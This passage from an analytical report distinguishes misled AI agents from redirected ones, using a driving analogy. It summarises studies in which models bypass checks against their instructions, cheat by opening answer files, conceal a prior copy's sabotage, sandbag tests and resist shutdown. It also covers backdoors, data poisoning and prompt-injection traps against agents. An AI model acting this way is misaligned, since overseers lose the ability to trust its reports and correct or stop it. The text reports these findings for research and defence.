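Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on such assumptions. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer watches people act and tries to infer the reward they are pursuing. Most methods assume that people act optimally apart from random slips. Real people also make systematic mistakes, so the computer has to infer both a reward R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns a reward into behaviour, biases included. Together they produce the person's policy π:

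p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy is enough to prove this. The observer in this argument already knows what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer would give no new information.

Every reward is therefore compatible with the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. For a car that drives past a stop sign, the pairs are as follows.

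| Planner | Reward | Resulting description of the car |
|---|---|---|
| ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for everything | it has no goal and drives on by reflex |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | its goal is to do exactly what it does |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | its goal is to avoid what it does, and it always picks the worst option |

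Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, is little help in choosing among the three pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and reward. In any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs take only a little code beyond the policy, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

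A sensible account of a person is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann leave this as a conjecture, supported by evidence from psychology. Such an account has to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. The policy alone doesn't determine which of these effects are mistakes and which are preferences.

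Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the reward and pair it with a planner that pursues the reverse of any reward it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the change adds almost no code. A driver who wants to avoid pedestrians and does so competently is about as simple to describe as one who wants to hit them but always does the opposite of what would work.

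These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could encode the sensible explanation as a single letter. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

### Where beliefs come in

The theorem describes an agent by its planner and its reward, and doesn't treat beliefs separately. But Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the reasons people act suboptimally, so a false belief can count as a fault in the planner. The misled car then has its original reward and a faulty planner, while the redirected car has a sound planner and a changed reward. If anything may count as a planner, the theorem applies and no amount of behaviour can distinguish the two cars. It doesn't apply if testers may assume that the car updates its beliefs sensibly and chooses the option it expects to give the most reward, so the switching points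 above could tell the cars apart.

An appendix to the paper gives an example in which beliefs are explicit. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. These goals are opposites, but both lead to the same call. If Bob was bluffing and Alice hoped to lose, he misled her.

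Another appendix discusses redirection in people. If a manipulative advertisement makes someone buy a product, everything the person does is consistent with two descriptions. The person may now have a new preference and be pursuing it rationally, or may still have the old preference and have been made to act against it.

### What has to be added

People routinely judge each other's goals and often agree, from which Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Such assumptions are easier to defend for a car with a modular driving system than for a person, because engineers wrote the car's planner and can check whether its code has changed.

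Given assumptions such as rough rationality, an intervention can separate an agent's beliefs from its goals. Once Alice knew that Bob had the winning cards, she would fold if she wanted to keep her money and call if she wanted him to win. The equivalent for a car is to correct its information and see what it does. The test still depends on the assumption of rough rationality, because the degenerate pairs of belief and goal fit any behaviour.

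Investigators can also look inside the system. In the appendix, one version of Alice's decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the procedure would know her goal, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning measures that chance.

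A neural network's internal activity comes without labels, and researchers who add their own can get them wrong. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two published classifiers meant to detect deception from a language model's internal activity. The classifiers often flagged honest material as deceptive, such as open sarcasm or a deceptive line that the model was only asked to translate.

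Asking a model whether it was misled or redirected is not a reliable way to find out. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess when asked directly. Auditors can test their methods on these models because each model's hidden behaviour is already known.

### Investigating language models

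Language-model agents suit this kind of investigation because many of them write out their reasoning, and researchers can change their surroundings and run them again. *Model Incrimination* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether malign intent or something harmless, such as confusion, explains models' alarming behaviour in six simulated tasks. The investigators first read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then change the task to test them. Nobody knows the true cause in these cases, so the standard of proof is agreement between independent experiments.

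*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a follow-up article by the same group, classifies a harmful act as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm. This differs from the distinction between redirected and misled agents. For example, the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin was pursuing the wrong goal, but it presumably did not know that anyone intended otherwise.

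In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change. The library already contained many errors, and the check would block the change until the model fixed them. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the check instead, against its instructions. In its reasoning, it often remarked on how much work the fixes would be.

The investigators tested whether the model took the shortcut out of laziness, as it appeared to. If so, it should take the shortcut less often when it had fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had wrongly believed that the errors should stay, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when asked about the situation as an outsider. It never did, so a false belief about the task is an unlikely explanation.

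It is less clear whether the model knew that the user would object. The investigators let it choose how broadly a reviewer would check its work, expecting that a model that knew would prefer a narrow review that would miss the shortcut. It chose a narrow review no more often after cheating than after honest work. But it may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't know.

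In another task, a model had to find a secret number using unreliable hints, and it could cheat by opening the file that contained the answer. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, in an earlier account of the project, report that Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8 per cent of runs. When asked afterwards, it called its own conduct legitimate about 80 per cent of the time, but it never said so of the same conduct by someone else. The model apparently had the information to recognise the shortcut as wrong, so its sincere-sounding defence is poor evidence that it falsely believed the shortcut was allowed.

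Singh and Kroiz also tested whether a difference in behaviour came from a difference in belief. DeepSeek R1 found a note saying that an earlier copy of itself had sabotaged a test to keep AI out of autonomous weapons. It concealed the sabotage in 46.9 per cent of runs, but in only 7.4 per cent when the note named a whistleblowing employee as the saboteur. R1's reasoning expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions, 12.2 and 16.6 per cent, which suggests that the difference did not arise because R1 trusted its own copy more. Singh and Kroiz think R1 was trying to stay consistent with its earlier self.

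Experiments that change one thing at a time can miss a real cause. In a task about a company that sold surveillance technology to Myanmar, the model Kimi K2.5 warned investors in 65 per cent of runs. Moving the company to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. After the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, moving the company to Sweden lowered the rate from 19 to 3 per cent. The model's stated reasons were also misleading. It mentioned protecting investors more often than ethics, but removing the ethical problem had the largest effect.

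### The dispute over deliberate underperformance

The most disputed case is *sandbagging*, deliberately scoring badly on a test. Models took an arithmetic test after reading a document that said they would not be deployed and would have their knowledge of arithmetic removed if they scored above 50 per cent. R1 underperformed in 60.5 per cent of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6 per cent. They may have done so because they had a goal of being deployed or keeping an ability, or because they falsely believed the user wanted a low score.

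R1's reasoning showed that it was often confused about what the user wanted, so Singh and Kroiz changed the materials to make clear that the document was not an instruction to do badly, without telling the models to do their best. Sandbagging fell to 4.2 per cent for R1 and to zero for o3. They concluded that misunderstanding explained nearly all of the sandbagging in both models. They were less confident about o3 because they could not see its full reasoning.

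A researcher behind an earlier study of o3 objected in the comments that confusion could not explain everything o3 did. The model had underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or abilities, but not when the stated consequence was something like a spreadsheet update or a change in EU regulation. If it had mistaken stated consequences for instructions, it should have underperformed in those cases too.

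Singh and Kroiz's side replied that the test had opened by telling the model its developers wanted to see whether it could be deployed. Only a threat to deployment conflicted with that sentence, so confusion could still explain the pattern. The critic then presented results from prompts without the sentence. With a minimal prompt, the threat still produced an accuracy gap of 10.6 per cent, while the unrelated consequences produced no significant gap under any of seven prompts.

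The team accepted that these results met the objection. It withdrew the strong wording about o3 but stood by its conclusion about R1. The two sides still disagreed about method. The critic argued that one can nearly always find an edit that makes bad behaviour disappear, so its disappearance shows little. The team replied that these edits had a narrow purpose, and that it had developed them on R1 before applying them to o3 without adjustment.

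The critic has a point, because stopping after a correction shows that a false belief was necessary for the failure but doesn't show that the goal was intact. In the mixed case, where the invented car's belief and penalty have both fallen, the car stops once it learns that the sign is there, even though four fifths of the penalty is still missing. Similarly, a model with a weak goal of its own may behave well once its instructions are clear.

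### Did the models resist being shut down?

A similar dispute arose over an experiment in which the research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models, especially o3, sabotaged the shutdown, even when Palisade had told them in advance to allow it. Gupta and colleagues recount that Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), who also worked on *Model Incrimination*, traced much of this apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

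The experiments mainly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as resistance. When instructed in advance to allow shutdown, the model complied in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. In the rest, it tried to finish the maths or save its work, and often considered whether the shutdown message was the real puzzle. When the instructions stated that allowing shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied every time, even when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

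The same clear instructions ended the resistance in o3 and the smaller o4-mini, over 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time the shutdown came after they had finished the maths. A model that valued its own survival above its instructions should have resisted then too.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording in their own set-up, it again worked less well than theirs. They took this as further evidence that small changes in instructions matter a great deal, but did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

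Critics thought the reanalysis missed why the result was worrying. An agent with almost any task has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. An instruction that gives shutdown priority can override that reason in one case, but developers cannot write one for every harmful shortcut. Nanda's side answered that resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task is different from having a lasting goal of survival, and easier to control through instructions.

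Both sides could accept the same data. An agent that avoids shutdown to finish the maths is pursuing a subgoal, as a taxi does when it chooses the airport, and its final goal is still the one the user set. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the agent was redirected. The critics worry that an agent can do serious harm without being redirected.

### How much evidence a claim needs

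Observers have over-interpreted behaviour before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. According to Gupta and colleagues, the paper warns against relying on anecdotes, attributing too many human traits and using mental language that the evidence doesn't support.

Gupta's group asks researchers to match each claim to one of three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows how often something happens under stated conditions, such as a car passing a stop sign in nine runs out of ten. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably causes a harmful effect in realistic conditions, such as near-collisions at different speeds and in different weather. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires interventions and tests of rival explanations. "The car drove on because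 it missed the sign" and "the car drove on because its penalty was too low" are both causal claims.

Even behavioural figures can depend on how researchers score them. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of model answers with different automated judges and cut-off rules, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

It may also be unclear what counts as bad behaviour. *Propensity Inference (2026)* varied the conditions under which models act without permission, and identified four test environments in which such an act might not go against human intentions. In one, a model could report apparent espionage by its own developer to someone claiming to be from the US Department of Justice. The researchers repeated their analysis without these four environments. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, adds that researchers find alarming behaviour by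 searching for it, so its frequency in ordinary use is unknown.

Requiring strong evidence before acting is risky when the danger is serious. Gupta's group acknowledges that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. The group argues that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody presents it as proof of intent. Similarly, a company can stop using a car that runs stop signs before anyone knows why it does so.

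### Systematic and random errors

Another way to study failures is to ask whether they are consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, the part that is the same in every attempt, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error.

An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and an incoherence of 1 means its errors are random. Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were not consistently more coherent. They suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

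A misled agent can be just as systematic in its errors as one whose goal has changed, so systematic errors don't show that the goal changed. Suppose a car scores 0 for stopping, which is correct, and 1 for driving on. If it drives on in a share p of its runs, its bias is p and its variance is p(1 − p), which give an error of p and an incoherence of 1 − p. A car that never detects a hidden sign and the car with the reduced penalty both drive on every time, so both have an incoherence of 0.

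A deliberate attack can also produce errors that look random. If a hiding attack works in half of all approaches because the light changes, the car's incoherence is 0.5, even though the same attack causes each failure. Incoherence therefore shows how consistently the car fails, but not whether the failures come from false beliefs or wrong goals.

Measuring an agent's incoherence is more useful for choosing a remedy than for showing whether the agent was misled or redirected. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at a task reduced incoherence, because random errors partly cancel out. This would not help a misled car if every attempt used the same false camera image, nor would it restore a changed penalty. Measuring incoherence also requires a known right answer, which is easier to specify for a stop sign than for an agent with an open-ended task.

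### After a driving failure

If a car with a modular driving system runs a stop sign, investigators who have its records can start with its list of detected objects. If the sign is missing from the list but photographs show it was there, the car probably had a false belief. If the list includes the sign in the right place with high confidence, the fault is more likely to be in the planner, its cost function or the brakes.

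Investigators can replay the drive in a simulator and correct the car's information. It is better to leave the altered sign in view and provide the correct information another way, for example by adding a stop sign directly to the car's list of detected objects, because replacing the altered sign with a clean one might also remove a backdoor's trigger. A misled car should then stop, while a planner trained to accelerate at the altered sign should still drive on.

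If the car stops, the investigators can raise the penalty for stopping in the simulator until the car drives on again. The switching point shows how heavily the planner weighs the sign. For the invented car, a value near 100 would suggest that the penalty for ignoring the sign is intact, and a value near 20 would reveal the mixed case. This test gives only the ratio between the two penalties. A sign penalty of 20 and a stopping penalty of 5 lead to the same choices as 100 and 25, so the investigators would also have to read the penalty settings to know which one had changed.

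| Diagnosis | What the records should show | What the replay should show |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated evidence | the sign was there, but the sensor data or object list was wrong | the car stops once it has the missing fact, with its usual costs |
| Planted false belief | accurate sensor data but a wrong detection or prediction | accurate sensor data changes nothing, but correcting the detection or prediction makes the car stop |
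| Changed goal | a correct belief, and costs or weights that differ from the approved version | the car drives on with correct information, and pursues the same result by other routes |
| Planted action | a correct belief and a particular cue in the scene | the car drives on with correct information, but stops once the cue is gone |
| Random error | no consistent difference from successful drives | the car stops in some runs and not in others |

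No single row is conclusive. Approved weights do not rule out a changed goal, because somebody may have corrupted the training before the approval, and a goal can also generalise wrongly without tampering. One failure in a thousand replays may be a random error or an attack that works only in particular light.

A driving system built as one learned model is harder to diagnose because it may have no list of objects to correct. Investigators can supply the missing fact through another sensor or in words, but if the car still drives on, they need to know whether the model registered the correction. An accurate answer to a question about the scene would be some evidence that it did. GPT-4o's advice to the robot car offers this kind of evidence because it mentioned the possible collision and still recommended moving forward.

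All of these tests require investigators to reproduce the incident. For software agents, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends saving at least the full record of messages and a copy of the files, and warns that even this may not be enough if the agent was using live outside services. The equivalents for a car are the raw sensor data, the map, and the exact software and weights it was running. If the manufacturer updates the car before anyone copies the old weights, investigators can still study what its cameras recorded, but they can no longer test what the car would have done with accurate information.

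## How does the distinction change a threat model?

Designers have to anticipate attacks before a failure happens. They usually start with a *threat model*, a description of who might attack a system, what access the attacker has, what the attacker wants, and which parts of the system the defender can trust. For the invented car at the junction, designers might assume that the attacker is a stranger who can put things beside the road but cannot reach the car's software. This threat model covers the misled car but not the redirected car, because somebody has changed the redirected car's penalty for running a stop sign, which the designers assumed they could trust.

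The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attackers by goal, capability and knowledge. An attacker may want to disrupt a system, make it produce wrong results that suit the attacker, or extract private information. With generative models, such as those behind chatbots, an attacker may also want to bypass restrictions on use. Capabilities range from only sending queries to controlling the inputs, training data, source code or model parameters. Knowledge ranges from almost nothing (a black-box attack) to everything about the system (a white-box attack).

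People do manipulate evidence when they can make money from it. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people to claim unemployment benefits. In another of the taxonomy's cases, researchers found 100 pages that attackers had disguised among 4,600 web pages for which a commercial phishing detector gave uncertain results. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. None of the taxonomy's main real-world cases involves a vehicle. A threat model for cars therefore has to rely mostly on what researchers have shown to be possible, and it is hard to say how many people would want to carry out such attacks.

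### Access, reach and persistence

The table compares typical cases of three kinds of attack.

| | Evidence manipulation | Instruction injection | Goal corruption during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the agent's surroundings, or the signals that reach its sensors | any text the agent will read, such as a sign, web page or email | the training data, reward, weights or code |
| Timing | while the agent is working | while the agent is working | before deployment, or before an update |
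| Reach | the agents that pass one place | the agents that read the text | every copy of the model |
| Once the cause is removed | the agent recovers when it gets accurate evidence | the agent usually recovers when the text leaves its input | the changed goal remains until somebody repairs or replaces the model |
| Visibility to bystanders | often visible, but easy to mistake for dirt or damage | visible on a sign, often hidden on a web page | nothing to see until the model misbehaves |
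| Who can repair it | whoever looks after the place | whoever controls the text, and the developer, who can limit whose orders count | the developer or the model's supplier |

How much harm an attack can do depends on both its reach and its persistence. If somebody alters a stop sign that 200 cars in a fleet pass each day, and a road crew replaces it after three days, the attack has 600 chances to work. If somebody instead plants a backdoor in the model that all 10,000 cars in the fleet run, and each car meets the trigger about once in 100 days, the fleet meets it about 100 times a day. That is half as often as it met the altered sign, but the backdoor remains until the manufacturer finds the fault and sends out a repaired model. If that takes 60 days, the attack has about 6,000 chances.

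The attacker's effort and risk also differ. All 10,000 cars may share the weakness that the altered sign exploits, so the attack could work at other junctions, but the attacker would have to make another risky visit to alter a sign at each one. A corrupted model reaches each additional car with no extra effort or risk.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at deployment, because the attacker has to plant the response and then show the model the trigger. Needing both would make a backdoor harder to carry out than hiding a sign. But the attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger if it is an everyday object, such as a red balloon, because the car will eventually encounter one in ordinary traffic.

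An outsider can sometimes reach the training data. Developers of large models collect text and pictures from all over the web, and some public datasets are just lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content. A company that trains only on its own cars' recordings avoids this risk, unless it builds on a vision-language model that somebody else trained on web data.

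### False evidence that outlasts its source

The most important exceptions to the table are agents that keep what they have learned. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on web pages and other content designed to exploit AI agents, contrasts attacks on perception, which are short-lived, with attacks on memory, which can last across sessions and users. In one experiment the paper describes, poisoning an agent's memory or knowledge base worked more than 80 per cent of the time and hardly changed the agent's ordinary behaviour.

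This is still a false belief, which accurate information can correct, but removing the original source is no longer enough because someone also has to find the stored copy. In their survey of robots and other embodied agents, Liu and colleagues warn that an agent that summarises its own past may turn planted content into what looks like experience. Only 2 of the 58 attack studies they collected deal with this kind of stored context. Cars with spatial memory have a mild version of the problem, since the memory that helps them when a real sign is hidden also preserves false signs.

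False evidence can spread as well as last. Franklin and colleagues describe attacks on navigation apps in which fake users, or "ghost riders", reported false traffic and steered real drivers towards a single bottleneck. Drivers could receive the false evidence without passing any particular place. A fleet that shares a map would have the same weakness if one car's false detection could enter the map unchecked.

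False evidence can also become training data. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent data because normal readings drift. An attacker who imitates a compromised sensor's signals during retraining can teach the detector that such signals are normal, so that it misses a real attack later. Manipulating the evidence therefore changes the model lastingly, without a break-in to the training system. The result is a planted false belief, because the detector's purpose hasn't changed. A driving model that learned by copying cars that had driven past altered signs might instead learn the action itself.

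Injected instructions can spread from one agent to another, much like a computer worm. An email can instruct an assistant to forward it to everyone in the user's address book. *AI Agent Traps* describes a simulation in which an image placed in one agent's memory passed from agent to agent until almost all of them misbehaved.

Goal corruption does not always require access to training. Some agents learn from rewards while they work, without any change to their weights. Franklin's group cites research in which an adversary made such agents perform worse by corrupting a fraction of those rewards. Clearing the agent's record of recent rewards would presumably remove the effect, so this form of corruption would be about as temporary as a planted sign.

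Whether people can see an attack depends on the medium. They can see a sign that a car reads, even if they do not recognise it as an attack, but web pages contain code that software reads and people normally never see. In a test with 280 web pages, instructions hidden in this code changed an AI model's summary in 15 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A website can also detect an AI agent and show it a different page, so a person who checks the same address will find nothing wrong.

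### Where published taxonomies draw the line

*AI Agent Traps* compares the problem of defending against such traps to a self-driving car's need to recognise and reject tampered road signs. It sorts the traps into six categories by which part of the agent or surrounding system they target, rather than by whether they mislead the agent or redirect it.

| Category | Target | How it works | Likely result |
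|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | perception | hides commands where software will read them and people will not | the agent follows an injected instruction |
| Semantic manipulation | reasoning | slants the information without giving an order | the agent is misled |
| Cognitive state | memory and learning | plants false records, or corrupts the examples and rewards an agent learns from | false records mislead the agent; corrupted rewards may redirect it |
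| Behavioural control | action | gives explicit orders, for example to send private data to the attacker | the agent follows an injected instruction |
| Systemic | groups of agents | sends signals that make many agents fail together | the agents are usually misled |
| Human-in-the-loop | the human overseer | uses the agent's output to tire or deceive the person who checks it | the person is misled |

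The perception category mostly covers hidden commands, while false or slanted information falls under reasoning. An engineer who concludes from research on road signs that attacks on perception are attacks on belief could easily choose the wrong defence for a content injection trap.

The evidence for the six categories is uneven. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Matija Franklin wrote on X that every category has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop categories as more theoretical. High success rates also need careful reading, because they can count partial control. On one benchmark, injected text partly took control of agents in up to 86 per cent of scenarios, but the agents completed the attacker's whole task far less often.

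Liu and colleagues come closest to the distinction between false evidence and unauthorised orders. They separate corrupted sensor signals from planted text that the camera reads correctly, and stress that the defences differ, because corrupted signals call for more robust perception and planted text for control over what a sign is allowed to change. They list corrupted training separately among their twelve "attack surfaces", even when an object in the street later triggers its effect.

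Of the 58 attack studies, 29 involve sensors and perception, 16 the supply of models and data, and 10 the meaning of things in the scene, and some studies count more than once. These figures measure what researchers have chosen to study, and Liu's group warns against reading them as a ranking of risks.

The NIST taxonomy instead classifies attacks by both their stage and the property they violate. Altering a sign at deployment and poisoning the training data can both be *integrity violations*, in which a system works against its intended objectives and gives results that suit the attacker. Those objectives are the ones the designers intended, so an attack can qualify without changing what the system pursues. The term therefore covers both a car that is misled about the world and one whose goals are corrupted.

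For generative models, the taxonomy treats injected instructions separately. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) lists separate documents on security controls for predictive, generative and agentic systems. A car with a sign detector, a language model and control of its own brakes could need all three sets of controls.

The word "goal" has its broadest meaning in the security lists that companies use for software agents. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most critical risks for such agents, and the first is "Agent Goal Hijack". In the version used by LatticeFlow (2026), a company that tests AI systems, this risk covers manipulating an agent's "objectives, task selection, or decision pathways", including through deceptive tool outputs and poisoned external data.

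Suppose somebody gives a false price list to a shopping agent looking for the cheapest flight. The agent buys an expensive ticket while still trying to find the cheapest one. This definition counts that as goal hijacking, although the agent was only misled. A broad heading makes sense for a checklist, since a company needs to know about both problems. It is less useful for choosing a remedy, because stricter rules about who may give orders would not have corrected the prices. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2026) does have separate entries for poisoned memory and the agent's supply chain, which set apart some of the more persistent attacks.

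### A planted sign under the vehicle rules

Vehicle standards classify the same failures by whether somebody meant to cause them. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers driving functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken, for example because a camera system cannot cope with low sun. It applies where safety depends on complex sensors and algorithms producing an accurate picture of the situation. It includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but expressly excludes cybersecurity threats. It also excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. This second exclusion seems to be aimed at a car's users more than at strangers by the road.

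ISO is revising the 2022 edition and began a study for a working draft on 3 July 2026. The new project still excludes cybersecurity threats, according to its ISO page.

The cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how manufacturers should identify threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, estimate how feasible each attack is and decide how to respond. Countries that apply UN Regulation 155 require manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system before new types of vehicle can be approved. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, a definition that covers a hacked brake controller more clearly than a sticker on a road sign.

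Still, the regulation's list of threats includes forged satellite-positioning messages and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to interfere with a gearbox sensor. Like the magnet, an altered road sign gives a working sensor a false signal. The list does not mention road signs, but manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk. A deliberately planted object therefore fits best under the cybersecurity rules, even though the attacker never touches a computer.

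An object that misleads a driving system by accident falls under ISO 21448. The regular pattern of a fence can confuse a stereo camera, and so can a similar pattern put up on purpose. The camera makes the same mistake in both cases, and the car's records may not show whether the pattern was deliberate. Liu and colleagues also separate the two, calling a natural misperception a safety failure and a deliberately caused one a "security-induced safety failure". A manufacturer whose safety and security teams work separately could miss the problem if each team assumes the other is responsible for it.

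Planted instructions are harder to classify under the same division. A car that obeys a stranger's poster has a security problem. But a car might also obey a stop sign printed on an advertisement, which nobody meant as an attack, and its inability to tell that sign from a real one is a weakness in the intended function. Engineers could therefore use ISO 21448 to test much of a car's ability to judge which instructions have authority, without considering an attacker.

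Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both false evidence and corrupted training. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to alter their behaviour, and lists data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against. It doesn't list injected instructions separately. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, which remain under EU vehicle-approval law. The Act requires only that new rules made under that law take into account its requirements for high-risk systems.

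None of these rules fully settles who is responsible once an agent has been deceived. Franklin and colleagues propose that the law distinguish content a software agent merely misunderstands from content designed to trap it. They consider it an open question how the agent's operator, the model's provider and the website's owner should share liability for a crime a compromised agent commits.

### Matching the defence to the cause

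Independent sensors, maps and consistency checks help protect a driving system against false beliefs. Suppose an attacker can fool a car's camera in 30 per cent of approaches and its lidar in 30 per cent. If the failures are independent, the attacker fools both in only 9 per cent. This protection shrinks if one object fools both sensors, and it disappears if the software merges their data before comparing them.

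A second sensor does much less against an injected instruction, because the sign that carries it is real and another camera would capture the same words. A second sensor would not disable the red-balloon backdoor either. It can sometimes help against planted false beliefs. If a corrupted world model predicts that a delivery rider will vanish, a separate detector that still registers the rider can expose the mistake, provided that its output reaches the planner without passing through that model.

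One defense against injected instructions is to limit who may give a system orders. Liu and colleagues recommend that each piece of information carry a record of its source, how far that source can be trusted, and what the information may influence. Text in the street could then inform a robot about the scene without replacing the task its user had set. They consider this more promising than filtering out malicious text, because a planted "turn left" is harmless as a sentence. The rule would still need an exception for genuine road signs.

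Limits on who can give the system orders don't prevent false beliefs, because someone who makes an obstacle look farther away hasn't given an order. They also do little against corrupted training, because the model can act on what it has learned without an order from outside. If the corruption has affected the part of the model that judges authority, the limits may fail altogether.

To guard against corrupted training, developers can control the training data and check where a model came from. A basic way to check data is with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher of a dataset releases the hash, and whoever downloads the data checks that it matches. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this against attackers who take over web addresses in a dataset. A matching hash shows that the data have not changed since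 the publisher released them, but a dishonest publisher can supply a correct hash for a poisoned file.

Testing or retraining a finished model is a weak substitute for knowing where every part of it came from. Further training on clean examples worked against the balloon backdoor, but other backdoors have survived fine-tuning or safety training. A developer who knows the origin of each part can at least go back to a version that predates the corruption.

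Clean training data would not have prevented the attacks on signs and sensors, which worked on models that nobody had poisoned. Developers can make a model's perception more robust by training it on altered images with the correct labels, but this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Goal misgeneralisation can also occur with clean data, and addressing it calls for more varied training.

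### Limits on what the car may do

A hard limit on actions can help regardless of why the system chose a dangerous action. The simplest example is a speed cap. A car travelling at 20 miles per hour has 44 per cent of the kinetic energy it would have at 30, whether it is about to hit something because of a hidden sign, a planted order or a corrupted reward.

A map can also serve as such a limit. When the hypothetical car used its map as evidence, the map protected the misled car but not the redirected one. If engineers instead add a rule outside the planner that the car must stop wherever the map shows a stop sign, both cars stop, because the rule doesn't depend on the planner's costs. A car that has read a planted order to drive on also stops.

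Of the 61 defence studies in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 46 cover the interface where a decision becomes an action. Similarly, a software assistant that reads emails from strangers might have no permission to send files, so an injected order to send one would have no effect. The NIST taxonomy advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed when designing systems, for instance by giving different permissions to the model that reads untrusted material and the model that acts.

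How well a limit works depends on the evidence it needs. A speed cap needs only the car's own speed, but a rule that the car must brake for obstacles needs their locations. A hidden obstacle won't trigger that rule, and a phantom one will trigger it for nothing, as happened to the Autoware vehicle. Liu's group describes attacks that exploit a robot's safety rules to make it stop repeatedly, and points out that even a perfect checker will approve a dangerous plan if somebody has falsified its data about the world.

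The checker should therefore have its own sensors where possible, and should not be a copy of the model it supervises, because the same attack could fool both. It also has to be fast. Large models that can judge the meaning of a scene are too slow to check every movement, so the survey suggests running simple geometric checks all the time and a larger model only when something looks unusual.

Limits can cause problems themselves. A cap of 20 miles per hour would be dangerous on a motorway, and a car that must stop at every sign on its map will stop at signs that the road authority has since removed. Limits also don't fix the cause of a dangerous order. A monitor that blocks a dangerous turn may not detect that the order came from a poisoned memory, which will produce the same order again. And the rule about stop signs protects the redirected car only if whoever changed the planner's costs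 could not also change the rule or the map, so the threat model has to state who can edit the rule and the map.

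## How should robustness be tested when both evidence and goals can be attacked?

Once designers know which attacks to expect, they have to test whether the system withstands them. If the trials mix false evidence with injected commands, two very different systems can get the same attack success rate.

Suppose a laboratory attacks each of two driving systems in 1,000 trials. It feeds the system false evidence in half of the trials and injects a command in the other half.

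| | Fails with false evidence | Fails with injected commands | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0 of 500 | 20% |
| System B | 0 of 500 | 200 of 500 (40%) | 20% |

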